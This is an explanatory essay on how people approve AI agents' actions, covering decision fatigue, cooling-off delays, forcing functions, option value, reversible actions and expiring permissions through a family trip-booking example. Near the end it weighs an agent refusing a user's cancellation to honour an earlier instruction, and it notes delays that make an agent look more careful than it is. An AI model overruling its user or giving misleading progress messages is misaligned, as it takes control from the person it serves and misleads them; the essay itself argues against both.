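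A factor of 22 means the data are 22 times more probable if fatigue has no effect than if it has one. The odds that fatigue has no effect also depend on what someone believed beforehand, so they aren't necessarily 22 to 1. Someone who thought decision fatigue was 50% likely to be real should drop to about 4%, and someone who started at 90% should drop to about 29%.

| Comparison | What changed with fatigue | Bayes factor for no effect |
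|---|---|---|
| End of shift or start, usual rating | Odds 7% higher | 67 |
| End of shift or start, urgency | 0.05 standard deviations higher | 22 |
| Before a break or after, usual rating | Odds 9% lower | 26 |
| Before a break or after, urgency | 0.04 standard deviations lower | 48 |

The differences were small, and around breaks they went in the wrong direction for decision fatigue.

However, the Bayes factors for the shift comparison probably overstate the evidence. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts, and Andersson and colleagues allowed for a very wide range. They describe a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, although the urgency scale runs only from 0 to 4. A hypothesis that predicts huge effects fits the data poorly when the actual difference is small. A rough recalculation from the published estimates, with expected effects of around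 0.2 standard deviations, lowers the 22 to about 0.7, which is close to neutral, and the 67 to about 2. Both factors for the breaks stay above 10.

The effect of a long shift on urgency plausibly lies between almost exactly zero and 0.10 standard deviations. Andersson and colleagues had set out to detect an effect of 0.20, half the size of the effect in an earlier study of surgeons. A large effect is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a small one is quite possible.

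Andersson and colleagues accept that a weaker effect might exist, or one that appears only in some people or some kinds of work. The nurses used software that guided them through symptoms, which might have protected them. The researchers didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, some of which the nurses may have spent on paperwork. The study also didn't check whether the ratings were right. If tired nurses rated more calls too high and more too low, the average could stay the same.

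### The wrong clock

A study could easily mistake a pattern in the same data for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning, 19.3% by six in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. Yet tired and fresh nurses who took calls at the same hour rated them almost alike. The rise probably reflects who calls when, since someone with a mild complaint can phone an ordinary clinic during opening hours.

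Most studies that report decision fatigue have trouble ruling this out. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, analysed 262,456 appointments with 2,909 Australian family doctors. They predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for, such as antibiotics, and fewer preventive drugs that take some explaining, such as statins for cholesterol. Over 15 more patients, the odds of prescribing antibiotics rose by 8.7%, while those of prescribing statins fell by 21.9% and osteoporosis drugs by 25%. A second sample from a decade earlier showed similar changes.

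Two of the five predictions failed. Prescriptions for opioids didn't change, and those for benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, fell slightly in one sample instead of rising as predicted. Maier and colleagues suggest that Australia's strict rules on these drugs explain the results, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the data.

The successful predictions could have another cause. If people with sudden infections get the last appointments of the day, doctors will prescribe more antibiotics and fewer statins then, however alert they are. Maier and colleagues had no record of which appointments patients had booked in advance. They also note that doctors may be running late by the afternoon, and time pressure would change prescriptions in the same direction as fatigue.

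*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) used an even larger set, about two million appointments in Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of appointments at eight in the morning and 8.0% at four in the afternoon. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. But the study's only measure of fatigue was the time of day, and soldiers who are too ill to work have good reason to come at eight, which could explain some of the fall in sick leave. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend, unlike those of the Australian doctors.

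*Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of poor decisions by hospital doctors, such as prescribing two drugs that counteract each other, across 1,306 working days. These signs were no more common after many days of work in a row, but each extra patient raised the odds of at least one that day by 10.7%.

Doctors with more patients have more chances to make a mistake, which accounts for most of the increase that Kruer and colleagues take as a warning about workload. Events occurred on 22.8% of days, and doctors typically had 13 patients. If every patient carries the same small risk, a fourteenth raises the odds of an event by about 9%, even if the doctor is just as careful.

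The table shows how these studies dealt with the time of day, and whether they registered a plan in advance.

| Study | Measure of fatigue | Plan registered in advance | Time of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues | Cases heard in the session | None reported | Three sessions a day, with breaks at varying times |
| Meier and colleagues | Cases since the last break | None reported | Controls for the session |
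| Maier and colleagues | Patients seen that day | None reported | Not separated from the number of patients |
| Gutman and colleagues | Hour of the appointment | None reported | Serves as the measure of fatigue |
| Kruer and colleagues | Days worked in a row | None reported, described as exploratory | Not examined |
| Andersson and colleagues | Time on shift, and breaks | Yes | Compares nurses at the same hour, or shortly before and after a break |

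Counting the papers in a review doesn't settle the disagreement. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) selected 23 articles from 1,027 and identified ten causes and four main effects. One of the articles found that 150 helpline nurses made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break, while another found small and inconsistent effects in 39,157 court cases.

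The review was meant to organise what researchers have written about decision fatigue, not to test whether it exists. It doesn't combine effect sizes, and some of its sources are interviews or surveys about how people feel. Choudhury and Saravanan mention Andersson and colleagues' result in their introduction but don't include it among the 23. They also describe their search plan as preregistered, but then explain that the linked page is an archive of materials, not a preregistration.

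### Telling fatigue from habituation

A parent who approves requests carelessly at the end of the day might be tired, but might also be used to the requests, bored by them or in a hurry. These causes need different remedies.

| Explanation | What makes it worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Mental effort of any kind, including the parent's own job | Rest |
| Habituation | Many similar requests that seldom matter | Rarer or more varied requests |
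| Boredom | A dull task with little at stake | A more interesting task, or a reason to care |
| Time pressure | A deadline or a long queue | More time, or fewer requests waiting |

If the parent is fatigued, rest should restore their attention even if the next request looks like the last sixty. If the parent is habituated, an unusual request should get attention even without a rest. A parent in a hurry may approve even the first request of the day without reading it, and a rest could make the hurry worse because the queue keeps growing.

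Researchers could test this by giving participants fifty routine approval prompts and then randomly dividing the participants into five groups. One group would carry on, another would rest for twenty minutes, and a third would switch immediately to a different kind of request. Researchers would offer the fourth group a bonus for catching mistakes and tell the fifth that they had as long as they liked. Everyone would then see an equally dangerous request.

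A rest might make people more careful for a few prompts even if they weren't tired, because habituated responses can partly recover after a pause. Researchers would therefore need to check how quickly carelessness returned. Boredom is harder than habituation to separate from fatigue, because a rest relieves both boredom and fatigue, and a bonus can make tired people try harder as well as bored ones.

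None of the approval studies included such a test. Refusals fell during Claude Code sessions, but the testers had no planned rest or change in the kind of request, so the fall could come from fatigue, habituation or boredom.

Better evidence comes from the code reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed, whose approval rate for agents' code rose over seven months. If ordinary fatigue had caused the rise, rest on nights and weekends should have undone much of it. Fatigue should also have affected their reviews of people's code in the same way, but approvals of that code fell in the same projects. Habituation to agents' code and growing trust in it both fit this pattern better. Fatigue could still have made reviews worse late in the day, but these figures don't measure that.

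### Rest breaks, daily limits and the hour to ask

The value of a rest break depends on whether the decline comes from fatigue or habituation. Turan's simulated reviewer, whose performance starts to decline after 25 requests, would catch 87% of the dangerous actions in a run of 50 if they were spread evenly. A break after the 25th request would raise that to 100% if the cause is fatigue and the break fully reverses it, but the rate would stay at 87% if the cause is habituation and the break has no effect on it.

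A break does little harm when nothing is urgent, and people may want one whether or not it improves their decisions. But designers shouldn't rely on breaks as a safeguard. An agent that sends thirty identical prompts before lunch and thirty after may still get sixty careless approvals. Sending ten prompts that each look different would probably work better, though that also needs testing.

The evidence doesn't support any particular daily limit on decisions. The Swedish nurses had handled about 26 calls by the end of their shift without a clear change in their ratings. Approval prompts may be different because they are short and repetitive, while each call lasted several minutes and involved a new patient. This makes habituation to prompts more likely, so it may be better to limit similar requests than the total number of decisions.

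Decision fatigue is also not a good reason for an agent to save important questions for the morning. It matters more whether the parent is free and has the necessary information. If that information will come from a phone call on Wednesday evening, being fresh on Wednesday morning won't make up for not having it.

Being sleepy late at night is different from having made many decisions. Meier and colleagues cite research that used the change to daylight saving time to show that sleepy judges rule more harshly. An agent that needs approval for a €1,140 fare at midnight should probably wait until morning to ask, provided the fare will still be available.

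An agent could try to learn the best hour to ask from its own records, but it could easily repeat the mistake of the time-of-day studies. Suppose the parent approves 95% of requests in the evening and 80% in the morning. The parent might be more careless in the evening, or the agent might be asking about payments in the morning and museum tickets in the evening. To find out, the agent would have to send the same kinds of non-urgent request at randomly chosen hours and check which approvals the parent later regretted.

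## Does making people wait lead to better decisions?

On Thursday evening the parent approves €1,140 for flights in the second week of July. The agent could pay immediately, or it could hold the payment for a day in case the parent changes their mind. A delay like this gives people time to reconsider, while a rest break at best restores their attention. Lawmakers have required such delays for decades, and some of the best evidence on them comes from outside software.

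### Before, between and after

A delay can come before a decision, between a decision and its effect, or after the effect.

French mortgage law makes borrowers wait ten days after receiving an offer before they can accept it, and the lender must keep the offer open on the same terms for at least thirty days. Borrowers can therefore read the contract and compare lenders without risking a higher interest rate.

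In some American states, the delay comes after the decision. A person who buys a handgun has to wait, typically two to seven days, before taking it home.

European Union law gives consumers time to reconsider after they buy. A consumer who buys from a business online, by phone or at the door can usually withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts when the goods arrive or, for a service, when the contract is made. The seller has to refund the price, but the buyer often pays the return postage. Since June 2026, businesses that sell online have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites.

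The parent could use this right to return a suitcase, but not to cancel the trip. The right doesn't apply to ordinary passenger transport, or to holiday accommodation, car hire and leisure services booked for specific dates. An agent would be making an expensive mistake if it bought the flights assuming the family had two weeks to change their minds.

An agent could delay at the same three points. It could show a shortlist on Monday and accept no choice until Tuesday, accept a choice but wait a day before paying, or buy a refundable ticket. The agent controls the first two delays, but the third is possible only if the airline sells refundable tickets. Unlike a French mortgage lender, an airline doesn't usually have to hold its price while the customer thinks.

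### Waiting for a handgun

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years. If gun homicides fell by 20% in the first group and 5% in the second, for example, they would attribute the difference to the waiting period. This comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so they also adjusted for background checks, poverty, income, alcohol consumption and other factors.

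Waiting periods went with about 17% fewer gun homicides, or 36 fewer a year in a state with an average number of gun deaths.

States that choose to introduce a waiting period, though, may also be doing other things about violence, so Luca and colleagues looked separately at waiting periods imposed by federal law. From February 1994 to November 1998, the Brady Act required background checks on handguns sold by licensed dealers, with a five-day wait to allow time for them. The Act imposed new waiting periods on 19 states, and the researchers again estimated 17% fewer gun homicides. But some of those states got background checks at the same time, so the result depends on how well the statistical model separates the two effects.

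Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, which suggests that people who had to wait for a gun didn't switch to another weapon. The evidence on suicide is weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% over the full period, but this result didn't hold when the model included a separate trend for each state. Some versions of the analysis also suggested that some people switched to other methods.

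This is good evidence that a delay of a few days can change what people do. It is less clear that buyers made better decisions, because Luca and colleagues counted deaths and couldn't observe what anyone was thinking. A buyer's anger may have passed before the gun arrived, or the buyer may have been just as angry but no longer had an opportunity to use the gun. Anger also tends to fade on its own, whereas the parent's doubt about the dates probably won't go away until somebody phones the grandmother.

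### Reflection or hassle?

A delay usually adds some inconvenience, such as a second trip to the shop or another message to answer. People may drop a purchase just to avoid that inconvenience, so we can't tell from a fall in purchases alone whether they reconsidered.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a delay makes people reconsider or only annoys them. Of 100 bookings, 10 are mistakes. Each mistake costs €1,000, and losing a good booking costs €200. With the first kind of delay, people drop five of the mistakes. With the second, they drop 5% of all bookings, good and bad alike.

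| Type of delay | Wrong bookings stopped | Good bookings stopped | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reconsider | 5 | 0 | €5,000 |
| People are put off by the hassle | 0.5 | 4.5 | −€400 |

Both delays stop five bookings, but the second leaves people worse off.

A designer could roughly estimate how many people change their minds by varying what happens when they do nothing. The agent would pay for one group's bookings after a day unless they cancelled, and let the other group's bookings lapse unless they confirmed them. If 3% cancelled in the first group and 12% let the booking lapse in the second, at least 3% had probably changed their minds. The nine-point difference would come from people who forgot, couldn't be bothered, or had doubts too weak to act on.

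With a right to withdraw, the buyer has to make an effort to undo the purchase rather than to complete it. The American law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers who had to offer cooling-off periods, and they reported that few customers cancelled. Perhaps most customers were happy with what they had bought, but others may not have known about the right or may have been put off by the paperwork. The cancellation rate also doesn't measure any effect on people who never cancel. Sellers may put less pressure on buyers who can back out, and buyers may take less care if they think they can return things.

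In the job-choice experiments by Simon and colleagues, people overrated the option they had chosen, but this effect faded within a week. A fourteen-day return period would be long enough for that, though a buyer who no longer wants the item still has to mail it back.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Software designers borrowed the idea of a forced delay partly from medicine, where doctors may take a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a forced delay on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

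Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, commit to their own answer first, or click a button to see it. Researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before they accept an answer. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
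|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped a lot when the AI was wrong, although people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference. Judging from the figures, people did slightly worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right, getting about 67% correct instead of 72%. By that rough calculation, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

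The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a 30-second wait works as well as committing to an answer. Participants in the wait condition were also told that the AI was processing the image, but the researchers had prepared its suggestions in advance. People might use the time differently if they knew the delay was deliberate.

*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes related experiments that Park and colleagues first reported in 2019. People made judgements in simple visual tasks with advice from an algorithm that answered either quickly or slowly. When answers came slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. If slow answers had merely looked more careful, people should have followed the bad algorithms more too. In interviews, participants said they often used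 the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's.

### What people do with the time

People may not use a delay to think. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested this by separating waiting from thinking. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week. One group worked without AI, and another had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. A third group had a chatbot that would only guide them until their draft contained a position and a supporting argument, and would then write text too. The fourth group's chatbot would start writing text after the same delay as for a matched person in the third group, regardless of how much the fourth-group participant had written.

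In the fourth group, 60 people gained access to the full chatbot before they finished. By then, 38 of them hadn't written a position and an argument, and 16 hadn't written anything. Some may have been reading the source material, but the delay didn't guarantee that people would work out a view of their own.

Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors without help. People who had been made to engage with the task took 17.4 minutes on average, those who had only waited took 20.3, and those who had the full chatbot from the start took 22.2. Accuracy was similar in every group, at 62% to 66%, so engagement made people faster but no more accurate. The delay alone seems to have saved less time. The comparison has weaknesses, since Su and colleagues recruited the fourth group later and a faulty timer prevented 14 of its members from getting the full chatbot.

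Giving people a specific question may be more useful than giving them time. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI without increasing people's mental load. "What if" questions, which asked what would happen if a step changed, worked less well, and asking both kinds brought no extra benefit. Yet users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their opinion of a pause is a poor guide to whether it works. Asking the parent "This plan assumes that the football camp is in the first week. Is that right?" would probably help more than waiting a day.

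Some forms of friction mostly give people more work. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six forms on 24 people, including one that blurred the chatbot's answer unless the user held down four keys. All six made short writing tasks longer and more demanding. They also made people feel more ownership of what they wrote, but their effects on memory were mixed. Chen and Gero conclude that extra effort isn't enough by itself, because people can spend it on the interface instead of the task.

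### When slowness passes for care

A delay can also make an agent look more thoughtful than it is. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people a chatbot whose answers started after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The same model wrote all the answers, and the software delayed some of them. People rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20.

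The wait helped people's own thinking much less. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question. The delay also had no detectable effect on how people prompted the chatbot or copied its text.

Longer waits don't always make people rate an answer more highly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. The site sometimes replayed a stored answer almost instantly instead of streaming a new one word by word. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. But among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones won no more votes,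 and visitors who waited longer for their first answers were less likely to ask a second question.

Slowness can even make people trust a machine less. According to *Slow response times undermine trust* (2020), people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they don't take an algorithm's apparent effort as a sign of quality.

Fin's *Slower Feels Smarter?* (2025) describes a test in which the company behind Fin, a customer-service agent, added 5 to 20 seconds to the agent's replies in a tenth of conversations. The share of conversations the company counted as resolved rose by up to two percentage points, mainly because more customers left without giving feedback or asking for a human. Some of them may have had their answer, while others may have given up. The share of conversations in which customers clicked to say that Fin had helped also rose, by up to 0.4 percentage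 points.

This vendor's test measured how customers perceive an agent, not how well they decide. The company charges its clients for each resolved conversation, so it could earn more from a delay even if some customers had simply lost patience. To its credit, it published the result and made Fin faster anyway.

An agent that delays a payment can avoid taking credit for work it isn't doing by giving the real reason for the delay: "I'll pay tomorrow at six, so that you can check the camp dates first. Tap here to pay now." A vague message such as "working on your booking" would be misleading if the work were finished. It might also backfire, as when one user suspected that a chatbot's "thinking" label was an excuse for loading problems.

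### Who should decide to wait?

Imposed delays can also be criticized as paternalistic. A parent who says "book it" may reasonably object if the agent decides they need another day to think. Handgun waiting periods are easier to defend because they partly protect people other than the buyer, whereas a parent who picks the wrong week mostly affects their own family.

The objection is much weaker if the parent chooses the delay. The agent could ask once, at the start, whether to wait a day before any payment over €500, and let the parent skip the wait at any time. But a delay that is easy to skip protects people less, because those who most need to reconsider may be in the greatest hurry.

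Forced reflection may not help everyone equally. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy mental effort gained more on average. When the AI was wrong, these people chose the best replacement 11% of the time with the forcing designs and 2% without them. For everyone else, the change from 3% to 6% wasn't statistically significant.

When a task is urgent, the opportunity to act may disappear while the person reflects. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to an AI helped people think critically under time pressure, but could make them worse at it when they had plenty of time. A delay that is sensible when people have time to spare could therefore do harm when a deadline is close.

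The agent should wait only if:

q × cost of a wrong booking > r × cost of losing a good one + expected cost of waiting

Here q is the chance that the delay stops a wrong booking, and r is the chance that it stops a good one. With the costs from the earlier example, if q is 5%, the delay saves €50 on average by preventing wrong bookings. If r is 1% and the fare is likely to rise by about €20 overnight, waiting costs about €22, so the agent should wait. If the fare is about to rise by €80, the agent should pay now. It should also pay now if the parent has already spoken to the grandmother and the camp, because q might then be only 1%, and the delay would save only €10.

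### Where delay has helped

The handgun laws suggest that a delay can help when a dangerous impulse is likely to pass. In experiments with AI, delays have helped most when people would otherwise have accepted wrong advice and had some way to notice the error. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked people after each decision how much they trusted a simulated AI, and tested pauses when trust was very high or very low. The pauses made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but didn't lead distrustful people to accept correct advice more often.

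Targeting pauses this way makes sense because doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. But Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably predict trust from how people used the system, and the parent would find it tiresome to rate their trust in the agent after every booking.

Forced reflection can also fail on serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three designs meant to force reflection didn't reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

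*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a proposal for scientists who work with AI, recommends basing the depth of a pause on the consequences of the decision, how well the person knows the field and how easily the decision can be reversed. This is sensible advice for an agent too, but the experiments with AI give it little direct support because most used small tasks in which nothing irreversible could happen.

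They also lasted minutes, so they can't show whether an extra day improves a decision about a family holiday. The parent would probably gain most from a delay that ends when something useful has happened. If the camp publishes its schedule on Friday at noon, the agent has a good reason to hold the payment until then. A fixed 24-hour wait starting Wednesday morning would end on Thursday, before the parent had learned anything new.

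## What should an agent do while the person may still change their mind?

An agent that holds the payment until Friday leaves the parent free to choose differently that day. Economists have a method for valuing that freedom.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the decision whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Developers who leave the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but nobody can restore it once they have built. If people will later learn more about what the land is worth to them, leaving it alone has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. A simple comparison of average costs and benefits misses this value, which exists even for people who don't mind risk.

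Economists call it quasi-option value, or, loosely, option value. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Take a version of the Lisbon trip with one traveller. The trip is worth €500 if they still want it after reflection, which has a probability of 70%, and nothing if they don't. They have three options:

| Option | If they still want the trip | If they don't | Average |
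|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable ticket now for €300 | €200 | −€300 | €50 |
| Wait, and pay €330 only if they want to go | €170 | €0 | €119 |
| Buy a refundable ticket now for €340, with a €30 cancellation fee | €160 | −€30 | €103 |

Waiting is worth more than twice as much as buying the cheapest ticket now, even though buying now is better than staying at home and the price is about to rise. Of the €119 that waiting is worth, €20 is what a ticket at €330 would be worth if the traveller learned nothing in the meantime (0.7 × 500 − 330). The other €99 is the quasi-option value, the average saving from not buying a ticket they turn out not to want (0.3 × 330).

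*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the value of information is €69, because a traveller who couldn't learn anything would buy immediately and get €50 instead of €119.

The flight may also sell out. If the chance of that is s, waiting is worth (1 − s) × €119. That is less than the refundable ticket's €103 when s exceeds about 13%, and less than the non-refundable ticket's €50 only when s exceeds about 58%. An agent that can't estimate s well should probably buy the refundable ticket, which gives up at most €16 compared with waiting.

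Waiting has this value only if the traveller learns something. If k is the chance that they will know whether they want to go by the time they have to pay, waiting is worth 20 + 99k, so it beats the non-refundable ticket when k is above 30%. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information arrives with time, whatever people decide. But some travellers don't realise they'd rather not go until they see the dates in their calendar. They would learn nothing by waiting, so a refundable booking would suit them better.

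Some of what the parent has to learn is about themselves. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) therefore fits their situation better than the abstract case of land whose benefits are unknown, because it bases option value on uncertainty about future preferences.

An agent may not learn this caution by itself. Mayer (2024), in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, trained simulated robots to help a simulated person whose goal kept moving around a small grid. The robots could permanently close off routes. When the person behaved randomly or made some mistakes, the robots closed off more routes the more often the goal moved. They rarely closed any when the person behaved perfectly. Such simple games are weak evidence about tasks like booking flights, but they are a reason to build the caution in.

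### Committing by degrees

A designer can often give the agent better options than the three in the table. Some airlines, for example, will hold a fare for a fee. If the traveller could hold the €300 ticket for €15, the hold would be worth 0.7 × 200 − 15, or €125, with no risk of losing the seat.

The agent can also draft the booking by choosing the seats and filling in the names without paying. If the parent decides to go, the agent can finish in a few seconds. Otherwise, it deletes the draft. An undo period works similarly, except that the agent goes ahead after a set time unless the parent objects. Both work only while the agent can still prevent or reverse the effects of what it does. If it has already typed a passport number into a hotel's website, the hotel may keep the number even after the agent deletes the draft.

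In a larger task, the agent can commit in stages, starting with whatever is easiest to undo. When booking a trip, it could first reserve an apartment with free cancellation, then buy the flights after the camp publishes its schedule, and buy the timed museum tickets last.

To plan the stages, the agent has to know which actions it can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action and a policy for each. The examples here are from the Lisbon trip.

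| Class | Example | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Searching for flights | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private itinerary after saving the old version | Act, then tell the person |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket with a known cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open the family's travel account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending passport details to a hotel | Never act without explicit permission |

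They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use, and labelled 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. The labels are only drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, the new ratings matched the drafts for 75, and most of the others moved to a more serious class.

An undo button doesn't guarantee that an agent can undo an action safely. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, someone else added a paragraph, and the software then restored the version from before the agent's edit. The new paragraph disappeared every time. A method that merged the two versions kept the paragraph, and it left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line. So if the grandmother adds her medication times to the shared itinerary, an agent that restores Monday's version could delete them.

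Zhai and colleagues tested what an agent should do when a person's change of mind conflicts with something the agent has already done. One method went back to the earliest conflicting action, undid the work from there and made a new plan. Another undid everything and started again. A language model rated the results about equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first method undid 0.8 actions per run, compared with 3.4 for the second. For a parent, that could mean paying one cancellation fee instead of three.

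An agent that had the final instructions from the start scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for the late change. The tools were also simulated. In real systems, the ability to reverse a payment or another outside effect is very rare, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously.

### Instructions that expire

An instruction, like an approval, can become outdated. "Buy the flights if they drop below €1,100" may be right on Monday and wrong on Friday, after the camp moves its dates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay and notes that the software may still treat the permission as valid.

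Some instructions are too vague even at the start. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, "Handle my travel" doesn't settle whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket.

One remedy is to write down the agent's limits and when its permission expires. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a standard for payments by agents, lets people sign limits in advance for purchases they won't be there to approve. The seller and the payment provider check the final purchase against those limits. AP2 recommends that the permission last only as long as the agent needs to finish.

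Short-lived permissions protect a parent who changes their mind, but the agent has to keep asking for new ones. *Authorization Architectures* warns that too many renewals tire people and lead them to grant broad, lasting permission instead. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes two levels of authorization to avoid this. A long-lasting delegation doesn't authorize any action directly, but it lets the system issue a short-lived permission for each task. The parent's request to arrange the holiday could last until July, while the permission to spend up to €1,250 on flights lasts until Friday at noon.

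If the agent can see an event that might change the parent's mind, such as a new camp schedule, the permission should end when that event happens.

The parent may also withdraw an instruction early. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that this should stop any pending actions as well as future ones. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that what the agent can still prevent depends on how far it has got. It can release the seats before payment, but afterwards it may have to pay a fee, and it can't take back a passport number it has given to a hotel.

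### Which preference should count?

Suppose the parent tells the agent on Thursday evening, "I always get cold feet. Once you've booked, do not let me cancel." On Sunday night, the parent writes, "Cancel the trip."

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

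Some philosophers and economists would look for the person's considered preference, what they would want if they were well informed and had thought it over. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind.

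This view explains why some wishes seem to be mistakes. A parent who asks for the second week without knowing that it clashes with the camp doesn't really want to miss the camp. Whether the view favours Thursday's instruction or Sunday's depends on what has changed. If the camp has moved its dates since Thursday, the parent was better informed on Sunday and the agent should cancel. If the only change is that the parent has had an awful weekend, Thursday's instruction has the stronger claim.

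The objection is that reflection has no special authority. It isn't obvious why what a parent decides when calm, with a list of facts, should override what the same parent wants when tired on Sunday and having to pack the bags. Reflection can also mislead people, as when the students in the job experiment temporarily changed their ratings to fit the offer they were choosing.

Another problem is that nobody can observe what a perfectly informed parent would want. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach that state of mind, and they cite work showing that software can't in general separate people's preferences from their biases by watching what they do. So an agent that refuses to cancel because a perfectly informed parent would want to go is overruling a real person based on a guess.

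On this view, the agent should follow the current request. The forum post *Static vs Dynamic Alignment* similarly favors an AI that follows what someone wants now over one that follows what they wanted during training. The agent might remind the parent of Thursday's instruction and cancel if they repeat the request.

I find this persuasive for most instructions, but it makes "do not let me cancel" pointless.

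### Binding a later self

The philosopher Jon Elster studied people who deliberately restrict their own later choices. His best-known example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release, so they would have failed him if they had followed his latest preference.

For someone like this, a refundable ticket has a drawback that the earlier calculation left out. Suppose half of the 30% who no longer want the trip only have cold feet and would enjoy it as much as the others if they went. With a non-refundable ticket, they go anyway because they can't get their money back. With either of the other options, they drop out.

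| Option | Average before | Average with cold feet |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket | €50 | €125 |
| Wait | €119 | €119 |
| Refundable ticket | €103 | €103 |

The non-refundable ticket is now the best option by a small margin. Keeping a choice open is valuable only if the person will choose better later, and people commit in advance when they expect to choose worse.

The agent can't know on Sunday whether the parent has cold feet or a good reason, so when the parent gives the instruction on Thursday, it can ask which reasons for canceling it should accept. Ulysses knew what the danger was and when it would end, and his sailors could untie him once they had passed the island. The parent could be equally specific: "Until the fifteenth, don't cancel just because I'm stressed about work. If the camp moves or somebody is ill, cancel."

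Even then, the agent should probably delay the cancellation and ask for a reason, rather than refuse outright. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system can commit to carrying out a plan in a way that people often can't, as long as the person can't switch it off. For a family holiday, being unable to switch off the agent would be far worse than having last-minute doubts. The parent can also phone the airline, so the agent's resistance could only make cancelling harder.

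### When the agent changes what the person wants

So far, the parent's preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the agent, but an agent can also change them. The parent might choose differently if the agent asks "Shall I secure the second week before the price goes up?" rather than "Would you like more time to compare the two weeks?"

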